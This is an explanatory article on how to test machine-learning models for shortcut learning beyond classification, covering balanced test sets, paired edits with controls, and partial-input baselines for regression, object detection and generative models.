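# Testing for Shortcut Learning in Regression, Object Detection and Generation

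## Shortcut learning and why its tests were built for class labels

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model relies on a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in its training data, instead of on what the task is about. For example, in *Shortcut to Nowhere*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate the rotation angle of a handwritten "2", between 0 and 180 degrees. In the training images, each of four background colours appeared mostly with its own 45-degree range of angles. On test images with every colour equally common at every angle, the network's estimates were off by 12.9 degrees on average, and by 91.9 degrees for the worst combination of colour and angle.

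The background colour here is the cue. Its association with the angle in the training images is a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data. The shortcut is the network's use of that association. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) makes the same distinction, which matters for testing because a dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a particular model does not use. A network can also rely on a cue only partly. One that used only colour, always guessing the middle of that colour's range, would be off by about 59 degrees on average, so this network had evidently learned a good deal about rotation as well.

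Animal psychologists encountered the same problem with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. The horse answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when it could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when it could not.

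### Why ordinary training permits shortcuts

The usual way to train a model is to adjust its parameters until the average error over the training examples is small. In symbols, training minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its correct answer, f the model and ℓ a measure of error. The cue has no place in this formula, as Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out. If the cue predicts the answer and is easier to pick up than the intended feature, a model that uses it will bring the average down perfectly well.

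Testing on more data of the same kind does not expose shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with pictures of stars and moons. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A network could classify these images by at least three rules: shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position. All three rules also work on new images made the same way, so testing on those images cannot show which rule a network uses. The simple network that Geirhos and colleagues trained used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes. People would classify by shape, but a network cannot infer that preference from the training images.

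This explains why shortcuts are possible, but not why models so often prefer them. Steinmann and colleagues list several explanations from earlier work, including that the cue is often simpler or less noisy than the intended feature. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) work out a mechanism for the case where most of the training examples share the cue. They split a network's output into components, and the remaining error in each shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where λ is the component's eigenvalue, η is the learning rate and t is the training time. Training therefore fits components with larger eigenvalues faster. Components that correspond to large clusters of examples have large eigenvalues, so the network first learns the feature that dominates most of the data. That feature also keeps more influence on the finished model, provided the examples within each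 cluster vary. The proofs cover only linear networks, and the support for more realistic ones is experimental. In a small image network trained on pictures of birds, the components with large eigenvalues depended mostly on the background.

### The standard test: Waterbirds

Those pictures come from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, constructed for this purpose. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to say whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and the background is the cue. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, or cells. The training set fills them very unevenly:

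| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 95% of waterbirds (aligned) | 5% of waterbirds (conflicting) |
| Landbird | 5% of landbirds (conflicting) | 95% of landbirds (aligned) |

A case is aligned if the cue points to the right answer and conflicting if it points to a wrong one. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of images drawn in these proportions and wrong on every conflicting one. An ordinary test score would barely reveal the fault. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used a balanced test set, meaning one in which the background no longer predicts the label. It had as many landbirds on water as on land, and the same was true of the waterbirds. They measured accuracy separately in each of the four groups and reported the lowest, called the worst-group accuracy, alongside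 the average.

With ordinary training, a standard image network reached an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so it is roughly what a conventional test would have reported. Yet the same network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. That fits another observation in the survey by Steinmann and colleagues, that large models may memorise the exceptions to a cue.

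Along with the shortcut, having only 56 images to learn from surely contributed to the low score, but the images evidently held enough information to do much better than 60%. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on the same images to minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, and stopped the training early, the networks reached 86.0% in their worst group.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still uses Waterbirds, along with a version that has corrected labels, and still scores methods by their lowest accuracy across groups.

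### What the test takes for granted

The procedure works because the tester can list every combination of label and cue, put enough images into each, and count the correct answers. This assumes a finite list of labels, groups the tester can count, and answers that are either right or wrong. Ye and colleagues include the first two assumptions in their formal definition of a spurious correlation, where the target is one of K classes and a group is a pair of a class and an attribute. Sagawa and colleagues used at most six groups in their main experiments.

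In regression, where the output is a number such as an age or a temperature, there is no finite list of labels. A tester can divide the range into bins and treat each pair of bin and cue value as a cell, as Xu and colleagues do, but the task doesn't define the bins, so the tester has to choose their width. Narrow bins leave little data in each cell. One dataset that Xu and colleagues use has photographs of people aged 1 to 116 in five ethnic groups. One-year bins would give 580 cells for 3,730 test images, or about six images per cell. Some cells have no training images.

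Nor is a numerical answer simply right or wrong. An estimate of 41 for a person of 40 is a good one, and an estimate of 70 is not. The usual score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the predicted and the true numbers:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|,

where ŷᵢ is the prediction. It comes in the units of the target, so an MAE of 7 on an age task means seven years. Shortcuts show up differently on such a scale. When Xu and colleagues built a classification task and a regression task with the same link between colour and target, the classifier's failures on unusual combinations were close to all-or-nothing. The regression error grew smoothly with the distance from the range that usually went with the colour.

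An object detector receives an image and returns a list of any length. Each entry has a rectangular box, a class such as "dog", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Users normally discard entries below some confidence threshold. The set of classes is finite, as in Waterbirds, but an image no longer belongs to one group. A street scene may hold a car, a bench and a dog, each with its own relation to the background and to the other objects, so the tester has to assign groups object by object. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) did this in *ContextShift* for 4,952 ordinary photographs and obtained 36,335 object-context pairs.

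A detector can also make several kinds of error. A reported box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together, and a common threshold is 0.5. A reported box that matches no object is a false positive. An object that no reported box matches is a false negative, or missed object. This last error can't occur in Waterbirds, because the classifier always returns one of the two labels.

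The usual summary score is average precision (AP). To compute it for one class, one sorts the reports by confidence and goes down the list, noting at each step the share of reports so far that are correct (precision) and the share of real objects found (recall). AP is the average precision over the levels of recall, and "AP at 0.5" is AP with the overlap requirement set at 0.5. Because AP combines precision and recall in one number, it can hide a change in either. When Zlotnikov and colleagues put objects on new natural backgrounds, one established detector, Faster R-CNN, missed more than three times as many objects as before, while its false positives fell by 42%. Its AP-based robustness score was 0.89, on a scale where 1 means no loss, so a reader who saw only that score would have thought the damage was modest.

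**A generated image or text.** A conditional generator produces an image, video or text to fit a stated condition, such as a prompt or a set of attributes. The label has moved from the output to the input, and the spurious correlation may now lie between two parts of the condition. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, describe this for diffusion models, which create an output by removing noise from it step by step. If a class label and some other attribute usually occur together in the training data, requests for a rare combination can yield distorted samples. Sakurai and Yamanishi want the model to perform well when

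p(label, attribute) = p(label) · p(attribute),

that is, when a user sets each condition independently of the other. This is close to the idea of a balanced test set, applied to requests.

A tester can write out every combination of a few attributes, but not every free-form prompt. The larger difficulty is that there is no single right answer to compare the output with. Many different pictures would satisfy a request for a gull in a bamboo forest, and a picture containing both could still fail because the gull is misshapen. A person or another model has to judge how well the output fits the condition, so the score depends on the judge as well as the generator. The same is true for essays and summaries.

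### How few benchmarks went beyond labels

The available datasets reflect how much easier classification is to test. Steinmann and colleagues compiled a table of commonly used datasets with explicit spurious correlations, as of December 2024:

| Task | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Classification | 26 |
| Image generation | 1 |
| Language modelling | 1 |
| Reasoning | 1 |
| Regression | 0 |
| Object detection | 0 |
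| Total | 29 |

One entry is called "Plant Disease Detection", but its task is to classify plants as healthy or diseased. The entry for image generation is the Implicit Concept Dataset, which systematically pairs QR codes, watermarks and patches of text with certain outputs.

Steinmann and colleagues call for datasets on regression, summarisation, forecasting and generative modelling. They attribute the imbalance to the suitability of images, since people are good at ignoring cues that mislead a machine, and to the expense of annotating the cue in every example. Despite the zeros, some researchers had already examined context in detection. Zlotnikov and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which mismatched backgrounds made detectors worse, and an existing benchmark, COCO-O, tests detectors on paintings, cartoons and sketches. But COCO-O changes the look of the objects as well as their surroundings,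 so a drop in score cannot be attributed to the surroundings alone.

Dedicated benchmarks for both tasks followed in June 2026. Xu and colleagues assembled four regression datasets, each pairing a target with a cue: a person's age with ethnic group, outdoor temperature with camera, a poverty index with country, and a program's running time with programming language. From the 4,952 photographs, Zlotnikov and colleagues made 131,885 test images that change an object's surroundings, or its position, size or orientation within them. Both teams chose the cues beforehand. The organisers of a 2025 workshop on spurious correlation and shortcut learning had already objected to this feature of the older tests. They wrote in the SCSL Workshop's *Call for Papers* that benchmarks based on group labels give only limited guarantees, because they address a few known correlations and may overlook those that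 people would not think to annotate.

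## Deciding what counts as a shortcut when the output is not a label

Before building a test, an evaluator has to decide which features the model may use. This is easy for Waterbirds, because a bamboo forest in the background doesn't change whether a gull is a waterbird. The decision is harder for a model that estimates poverty from satellite images, because the country in the image is real evidence of how poor its people are.

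*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still describes the field as lacking a unified definition, and its own formal definition is for tasks with two classes. The definition that Steinmann and colleagues give in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* suits other kinds of output better because it does not mention classes.

### A definition that does not need labels

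Steinmann and colleagues start with a set of features, F. A feature can be a raw pixel or something more abstract, such as the colour of a bird's wing. A task is a mapping from input features to target features,

T: F_input → F_target,

where no feature belongs to both sets. Some of the input features are relevant, meaning that the intended way of solving the task involves them. A function c(fᵢ, fⱼ), with values from 0 to 1, measures how strongly an input feature fᵢ correlates with a target feature fⱼ in the data. The correlation is spurious if fᵢ is not one of the relevant features, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its output on a spurious correlation.

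A correlation can be spurious no matter how strong it is. Ye and colleagues call the spurious attribute "non-predictive" of the class and assume that it occurs with more than one class, but Steinmann and colleagues object that a correlation of exactly 1 can be spurious too. A perfect cue is harder to test for because the original data contain no conflicting cases, so someone has to find or make them.

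Since F_target is a set, it can describe any output, from a single age to a list of located objects. For an image generator, it contains everything visible in the picture, so the evaluator has to decide relevance separately for each part of the output. If the prompt is "a nurse", for example, the word "nurse" is relevant to the person's uniform but arguably not to their sex.

Neither the definition nor the data determine which features are relevant. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if a model were asked to sort the Waterbirds images by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's features would be spurious. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) write in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that tasks are "always defined by humans". Correlations in the data are not enough to identify the relevant features. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used a toy grammar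 to show that a feature can correlate with the label even though changing it would not change the label. A feature can also be uncorrelated with the label even though changing it would change the label. Almost every input feature correlates with the label to some extent, so picking out the cues worth testing takes knowledge of the subject.

In practice researchers make this judgement on several different grounds. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers and recorded why each one considered a correlation spurious. Some papers gave more than one reason:

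| Reason | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| It does not hold on new data | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 36% |
| It is harmful | 28% |
| A person would not use it | 18% |
| It is not causal | 4% |

These reasons can conflict. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which correlate because both depend on the phase of the moon. The correlation is not causal, since raising the tide would not brighten the night, but it is stable, and a model could predict one from the other fairly well. Bell and Wang also found that researchers who appeal to new data rarely specify which data they mean. This is a serious omission because no model can work on every possible set of data.

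### Correlations from the world and from sampling

Steinmann and colleagues divide spurious correlations by origin. World-induced correlations exist outside the dataset, such as waterbirds spending more time on water than landbirds do. Sampling-induced correlations arise because the dataset is a distorted sample of the world, for example when a photographer's signature appears on all the pictures of waterbirds and on none of the landbirds. Bell and Wang describe a real case in which a network trained to detect pneumonia picked up on a metal token in the corner of chest X-rays. Technicians at different hospitals placed the token slightly differently, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

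An evaluator can often expose a sampling-induced cue with data from another source, such as a hospital that was not in the training set. World-induced cues persist despite careful data collection, so an evaluator may have to construct the conflicting cases, as Sagawa and colleagues did for Waterbirds. These correlations also tend to hold after deployment, so it is less obvious that a model is wrong to use them. Most of the disputes below concern this type.

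People sometimes put correlations in the data on purpose. An attacker can add a small coloured patch to some training images and give them all the same label, so that the patch later triggers that label on any image. Researchers also plant cues, but to test whether a model will use them.

### What it means for an output not to depend on the cue

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned the idea of ignoring a cue into a condition on the model's output. Let Z be the cue, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if the cue had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

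f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

For example, a model that scores the sentiment of restaurant reviews should give the same score after someone changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food". Such a paired edit is an attempt to produce X(z) and X(z′) for one input.

When the output is a number, two estimates will rarely match exactly, so the evaluator needs a tolerance in the units of the target. The edit to the input must also leave the true number unchanged, which is usually a matter of judgement. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, found a case where this can be proved. They trained a model to predict how likely one optimisation algorithm is to beat another on a given problem. The model's inputs were statistics about the values of the function that the algorithms try to minimise. Both algorithms use only the order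 of those values, so stretching them unevenly while keeping their order affects neither the algorithms' behaviour nor the true probability.

Stretching the values changed the model's predictions, although the true answer stayed the same. The model's R², a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A second model, which received only statistics that stretching cannot alter, scored 0.45 before and after. Tanaka and colleagues also tested algorithms that use the size of the values, either alone or together with their order. For these, stretching changes the true answer, so a falling score may only mean that the model failed to follow the change.

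For object detection, where the output is a set of boxes, Zlotnikov and colleagues write an image as x = (O, c), where O is the set of annotated objects and c is the context. A detector is invariant if it reports the same objects after c changes to c′. The evaluator has to decide how much the output may vary. A box edge that moves by two pixels is harmless, but a fall in confidence from 0.6 to 0.4 removes the object for a user whose threshold is 0.5. The true set of objects also has to stay fixed, so Zlotnikov and colleagues used only new backgrounds without detectable objects. Otherwise, a detector that correctly reported a car in the new background would have seemed to make an error.

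**An image or a text.** A generator gives different outputs to the same prompt, so comparing one output with another says little. Veitch and colleagues describe a weaker condition under which only the distribution of outputs has to stay the same, and this suits generators better. Even so, it can apply only to part of the output. If a user asks for a gull in a forest instead of a gull on a lake, the picture ought to change. What should stay the same is the kind of bird:

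P(bird type | gull, lake) = P(bird type | gull, forest).

An evaluator can estimate both sides by generating many images and counting the gulls. The same method works for text. For example, an evaluator could generate a few hundred reference letters for each of two applicants who differ only in first name, then compare how many of each applicant's letters mention leadership.

### Where invariance is the wrong demand

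A model that always returns the same number passes every invariance test. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) therefore distinguishes invariance tests from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip the true label. For a regression model that estimates the rotation of a handwritten digit, the equivalent would be to rotate the digit by 10 degrees and check that the estimate changes by about 10 degrees.

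For some features, invariance is not even desirable. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare two features that researchers have called spurious in language tasks. One is the director's name in a film review. Replacing it does not alter the reviewer's opinion, so a model should ignore it. The other is the word "not" in a task where the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another. Removing "not" often changes the right answer, so even an ideal model has to use it. Joshi and colleagues express the difference through two probabilities:

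- The probability of necessity is the chance that the true label changes when the feature changes.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example produces the label.

Necessity and sufficiency are both low for the director's name, while "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency. A model misuses "not" only when it treats the word as sufficient and predicts a contradiction wherever it appears.

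To test for that, an evaluator must keep the word and vary the rest of the sentence, and the result depends on what else varies. Joshi and colleagues showed this with another necessary feature, the number of words that two sentences share. The language model RoBERTa-large was right on 56.2% of the conflicting cases in one test set and 93.6% in another. The first set also required understanding grammar that was rare in the training data, so some of the errors were probably unrelated to word overlap.

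A paired edit is sometimes impossible. For example, nobody can photograph the same person, at the same age, as a member of a different ethnic group. Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that an evaluator can check on ordinary data instead. Which condition applies depends on whether the target causes the input or the input causes the target. Age causes a face's appearance, so an invariant model's estimates for people of the same true age have the same distribution in every ethnic group. The estimates may still differ between groups overall if one group is older. In other tasks the input causes the target, as when the text of a product review determines how many readers find it helpful. If the cue and the target then correlate only because of a common cause, an invariant model's outputs have the same overall distribution for every value of the cue. The two conditions are generally incompatible,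 so an evaluator who applies the wrong one can fault a sound model. A model can also meet the right condition without being invariant.

### Regression: when the cue carries real information

Xu and colleagues count a feature as a shortcut risk if its relationship with the target differs between training and test, that is, if p_train(y | a) ≠ p_test(y | a) for a target y and an attribute a. Tanaka and colleagues have a stricter definition. In training, the cue must add information about the target beyond what the relevant features already provide, and in deployment it must add none:

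p_train(y | relevant, cue) ≠ p_train(y | relevant)

p_deploy(y | relevant, cue) = p_deploy(y | relevant)

Both definitions refer to the data on which people will use the model, and for the poverty index, that data determines whether relying on the country counts as a shortcut. Suppose an agency surveyed part of a country this year and wants estimates for the villages it missed. Two villages in different countries may look the same from above, but the one in the poorer country is probably poorer. A model that takes the country into account will make better estimates, and it is hard to see what is wrong with that.

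The same model is a bad choice for an agency that wants to find poor districts in rich countries. If it relies on national averages, its estimates for poor districts will be too close to the country's mean, and the agency will miss the places it is looking for. The estimates will also be slow to reflect a war or an economic boom, and the model will have no average to use for a country missing from the training data. The balanced test set of Xu and colleagues, in which every combination of country and poverty level counts, is much closer to these uses than to filling gaps in a survey.

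Their pairing of running time with programming language is more questionable. A program usually takes longer to run in Python than in C++ because computers execute the two languages differently. Translating a program therefore changes its true running time, and a model's estimate should change too. This makes language a necessary feature in the sense of Joshi and colleagues. A model still takes a shortcut if it estimates the time mainly from the language and neglects what the program does. A balanced test set can reveal this excessive reliance, but a good model would still use the language to some extent.

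### Object detection: context as evidence

Context is often the only way to recognise an object. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a keyboard in a poor-quality image, which is hard to identify on its own but is almost certainly a keyboard if it is in front of a monitor and beside a mouse. *Exploring Person Context and Local Scene Context for Object Detection* (2015) reported that context helped most with small, partly hidden and otherwise difficult objects. But Jamali and colleagues also note that context makes objects in unusual places harder to detect.

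King, Leeds and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*, used context deliberately to recognise partly hidden groceries around one home. When they trained a separate detector for each type of scene, recall rose from 70.3% to 85.5%. Their other method kept a single detector and adjusted its scores. For each box it chose the object o with the highest value of

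P(o | box) · P(o | scene),

where the first factor comes from the detector and the second is the object's share of everything seen in that scene. This raised recall only slightly, to 71.0%.

The formula shows why using context is both sensible and dangerous. Suppose the pixels favour orange juice over soup by 1,000 to 1, and juice is 50 times rarer than soup in that scene. The product still favours juice by 20 to 1. If the pixels are blurred and favour juice by only 2 to 1, soup wins by 25 to 1, which is reasonable as long as juice really is that rare. In the dataset of King and colleagues, however, cartons of orange juice made up 21% of the items in the refrigerator and none of those in the cupboard. The formula therefore multiplies the score for orange juice in a cupboard by zero, and even a clear view of the carton cannot raise it. Tests in the same home will seldom reveal the problem,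 because the juice is nearly always in the refrigerator.

Context is thus legitimate evidence when the object is unclear and the scenes in deployment resemble those in training. It becomes a shortcut when it overrides a clear view, so that the detector misses a visible object or reports a keyboard in front of a monitor where there is only a book. This suggests sorting test objects by how recognisable they are when cut out of the scene. If a person could name the object from the cut-out alone, a detector that misses it on a new background has relied too heavily on context, provided the editing left no distracting traces. Missing an object that a person could not name from the cut-out is only weak evidence of a shortcut.

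### Generation: reproducing the data or obeying the request

Training fits a generator to the images or texts that accompany each condition in the data, so the correlations it reproduces are not obviously errors. Judging them requires separating prompts that leave an attribute open from prompts that state it. The prompt "a nurse" leaves the person's sex open, but a generator that produces a woman for "a male nurse" has contradicted the prompt.

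One position is that a generator should reproduce the proportions in its training data. If 90% of the training images captioned "nurse" show women, a perfectly trained generator will show women 90% of the time. Anyone who wants synthetic records that resemble real ones needs the generator to match these proportions. Bell and Wang acknowledge that the association reflects a fact about the world, since most nurses are women. Changing the proportions also means choosing new ones, and there may be no agreed basis for doing so.

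But a generator can match its dataset and still misrepresent the world. If the captions came from stock photographs, the 90% may be an accident of sampling. Bell and Wang add that a generator can reinforce stereotypes even when its proportions are accurate, so its developers have to choose between showing the world as it is and showing it as it could be. A generator that exaggerated the proportion, showing women 99% of the time, would not even be faithful to its dataset.

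The alternative is the goal of Sakurai and Yamanishi, independent control of each condition. They explicitly reject imitating the proportions in the training data. One way to pursue this goal, which they build on, is to weight each training example by

w = p(label) / p(label | attribute).

Suppose half of all training images show waterbirds, but only 5% of the images with a land background do. A waterbird on land then receives a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10 and a landbird on land receives about 0.53, so the two groups have equal total weight. The main argument for this position is that people use generators to make things that are not in the data, and a tool that follows only typical requests is of limited use. The position's weakness is that some attributes depend on each other for good reasons. The method also assumes that every combination has a nonzero probability, because otherwise computing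 the weight would involve dividing by zero.

Faithfulness and independent control both treat an overridden request as an error when the training data include examples of the requested combination. Faithfulness applies to the distribution of images given the whole prompt. If the training data include male nurses, the images captioned "male nurse" show men, so a generator that produces a woman for that prompt departs from the data and also fails to follow the prompt. The two positions disagree when the data contain no example of the combination. There is then no data for the output to be faithful to, and only independent control implies that the request should still succeed.

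The same error occurs in robots that follow verbal instructions. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) defines a shortcut as a case where the robot acts on an irrelevant visual cue that usually accompanied a task in training, instead of on the instruction. It measures the share of trials with new combinations in which the robot attempts the task that the cue suggests. This score excludes trials in which the robot understands the instruction but drops the object. An evaluator of image generators could likewise count pictures that follow the cue separately from those that are malformed.

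People can reasonably disagree about the right proportions for open prompts, and no test can resolve that disagreement. Someone illustrating an article on today's hospital workforce may want the actual proportions, while someone designing a careers brochure may not. An evaluator who includes open prompts should state which proportions serve as the reference and report the results separately from those for overridden requests.

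### Failures that are not shortcuts

Random error does not vary with a cue. If an age estimator guesses five years too high as often as five years too low in every ethnic group, it is imprecise, but nothing suggests that it relies on ethnicity.

Data leakage is a fault in the split between training and test data, where the test set contains something the model has in effect already seen. Tanaka and colleagues cite a criticism of their field's common practice of putting variants of the same mathematical function in both sets. The test then largely measures whether the model recognises the function.

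Gaming is the deliberate pursuit of a score. For example, a developer can add many low-confidence boxes to a detector's output. These boxes rank last, so they can add recall without reducing the precision of the boxes above them, and AP may rise even though the detector has not improved.

### A working test

An evaluator can settle most cases by writing down, before building anything, the task-relevant features, the cue, and a deployment in which the association between the cue and the target would no longer hold. The abstract of the NeurIPS tutorial *Out-of-Distribution Generalization* similarly calls for characterising the relevant changes in the data and establishing how the model should behave under them.

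Xu and colleagues use a dataset of images from 47 webcams to estimate outdoor temperature. The relevant features might be snow, leaves and the quality of the light, but a model can also recognise each camera from the buildings in view and use its identity as a cue. If the operator only wants to replace missing readings from the same 47 cameras, the association between camera and temperature will mostly hold, and knowing that a camera is in a cold place is useful. If the operator plans to install new cameras, the model has no history for them and may assign one the climate of a similar-looking street elsewhere. The model should then be tested on cameras that were absent from training, because a good score on new images from the old cameras would not show that it works on new ones.

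A drop in score on an artificial test set has little practical meaning if the evaluator cannot name a deployment in which the association would not hold. The exception is a cue that is unacceptable even when it is accurate, such as ethnicity in a credit score. The evaluator should test directly whether the model uses such a cue, even if using it does not reduce accuracy.

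## Four ways to construct the test, and how to score them

Once an evaluator has named a cue, there are four main ways to test for reliance on it. Two of them test a finished model. A balanced test set compares the model's errors across combinations of cue and target, and a paired edit compares its outputs on two versions of one input. A partial-input baseline tests a benchmark by checking whether a model can pass it with only part of the input. A planted cue tests a training method by adding a cue to the training data and checking whether the resulting model relies on it. Results about a benchmark or a training method don't by themselves show whether a given model relies on the cue.

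### The balanced test set

The Waterbirds procedure carries over to other tasks if the evaluator has test cases with known values of both the target and the cue. In general form, the steps are:

1. Count the training examples in each cell, to find out which cells are aligned and which are conflicting.
2. Collect about the same number of test cases for each cell.
3. Compute the model's error in each cell separately.
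4. Report the average over the cells, with equal weight for each, and the error in the worst cell.

For a numerical target, the evaluator also has to choose the bins. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) divides ages and rotation angles into bins with equal numbers of examples. This avoids nearly empty bins at the ends of the range, but the bins differ in width, so one may cover a few years and another several decades.

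A high error in the conflicting cells shows that the model does badly on such cases, which may be all a user needs to know, but it does not show why. The model may rely on the cue, it may have had too few training examples of that kind, or the cases may be harder for an unrelated reason, such as a camera that takes blurred pictures. The direction of the errors helps distinguish these explanations, because reliance on a cue moves estimates towards the value associated with the cue, whereas blur mostly scatters them.

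The worst-cell score can be too low by chance when cells are small. For example, if a classifier has a true accuracy of 80% in each of 20 cells, and each cell has 50 test cases, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 69% on average. Testing the worst cell again on new cases will show whether the gap is real.

A test set is balanced only for the cues that the evaluator listed, and adding more cues does not always improve the test. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in language data, while too much discards meaningful signal. Test sets have the same problem. If an evaluator chose film reviews so that "superb" was equally common in positive and negative ones, the test would penalise models for knowing what the word means.

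### The paired edit and its control

A paired edit avoids the problem of unequal cases, because both versions of the input show the same case. The evaluator needs editable inputs and a way to run the model, but not the training data. The evaluator takes a sample of inputs, changes only the cue in each, has a second person confirm that the right answer hasn't changed, and compares the model's outputs on the two versions. If the outputs differ by more than the model's ordinary variation, the edit caused the difference.

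But the edit may have changed more than the cue. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much this matters. They cut objects such as dogs, insects and musical instruments out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. A standard image network classified 96.2% of the original images correctly, but only 76.3% of the images with a background from a randomly chosen class. The new backgrounds may not account for the whole loss of 19.9 points, because the cutting and pasting may also have lowered accuracy.

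But Xiao and colleagues also pasted each object onto a background from another picture of the same class, so that a dog, for example, appeared where a different dog had been. The network's accuracy on these images was 82.3%. Editing alone had therefore lowered accuracy by 13.9 points, and the change of context by only 6.0. They point out that pasted images can contain rough edges and traces of the old background.

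The same-class version is a control edit, which repeats every step of the real edit but leaves the cue pointing to the same answer. Without this control, an evaluator may mostly be measuring how well the model handles flaws introduced by the editing.

Subtracting the control's drop in performance still gives only an approximate measure of the effect of context. If pasting makes an object harder to recognise, a sensible model may give more weight to the scene, which adds to the apparent effect. One way to check is to repeat the cut-out test from the previous section with the model in place of a person. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses backgrounds of plain black, plain white or random noise in which coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones.

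Edits can also test sensitivity if they keep the cues but change the right answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that dataset creators make such edits by hand for a sample of their test cases. One of their examples pairs a picture of two similar-looking chow dogs with a sentence that describes it correctly. Replacing "chow dogs" with "cats" makes the sentence false but keeps most of its wording. A model that relied on some quirk of the unchanged wording would still label the sentence true.

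An evaluator can use these contrast sets without knowing what the cue is, because a small edit leaves most cues in place. Gardner and colleagues made them for ten language datasets and found that one person could produce around 1,000 cases in about a week. They advise against looking at a model's answers while editing, because doing so would tailor the test to that model's weaknesses.

A model's score is its consistency, the share of sets in which it gets the original and every edited version right. This is stricter than accuracy. A model that is right on 80% of the originals and 80% of the edited versions could get both right in anywhere from 60% to 80% of pairs.

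Gardner and colleagues also stress that contrast sets can reveal a fault but cannot prove that there is none, because nobody can try every edit. The same is true of edits that change the cue, since a model that ignores a new background may still rely on the object's position in the frame.

### The partial-input baseline

An evaluator can run a partial-input baseline without having the model that people want to use. All it requires is a dataset whose inputs have separable parts, one of which should not be enough to find the answer. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe four steps:

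1. Choose the part of the input to keep.
2. Remove the rest from every training and test example.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test it on the reduced test set.

The new training matters because a model that has only seen complete inputs may fail on incomplete ones just because they look strange.

The best-known use of this method is in natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, false or neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained models on the hypothesis alone. On SNLI, the largest of their ten datasets, the model was right 69% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Models trained this way clearly beat the most-common-label baseline on six of the ten datasets,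 and on one they beat the best published result for a system given both sentences.

For a numerical target, the equivalent of the most common label is the single number with the lowest average error. If the score is MAE, that number is the median of the training targets.

A test that removes part of the input must not leave clues about what was removed. When Xiao and colleagues blocked out the objects in their photographs, the size of the gap still gave some information about the object. A model trained only on objects against black backgrounds classified about 23% of these images correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing.

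A high score shows that a model can do well on the benchmark without doing the intended task. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, gives an extreme example from a popular collection of real and fake news. A classifier that saw each article's topic label but none of its text told real articles from fake ones perfectly, because the two groups had no topic labels in common. A high score can also have a legitimate explanation, though. Poliak and colleagues accept that a model may sometimes judge a hypothesis without the premise by using knowledge of the world, such as the fact that humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes.

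A high score from a partial-input model does not show that a model given the whole input takes the shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. On SNLI, their partial-input model was 70% accurate and their full-input model 91%. They chose 300 examples that a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, and rewrote the premise of each so that the right answer changed. A model that used only the hypothesis would have kept its old answer and been wrong every time. The full-input model was right on about 73% of the rewritten examples.

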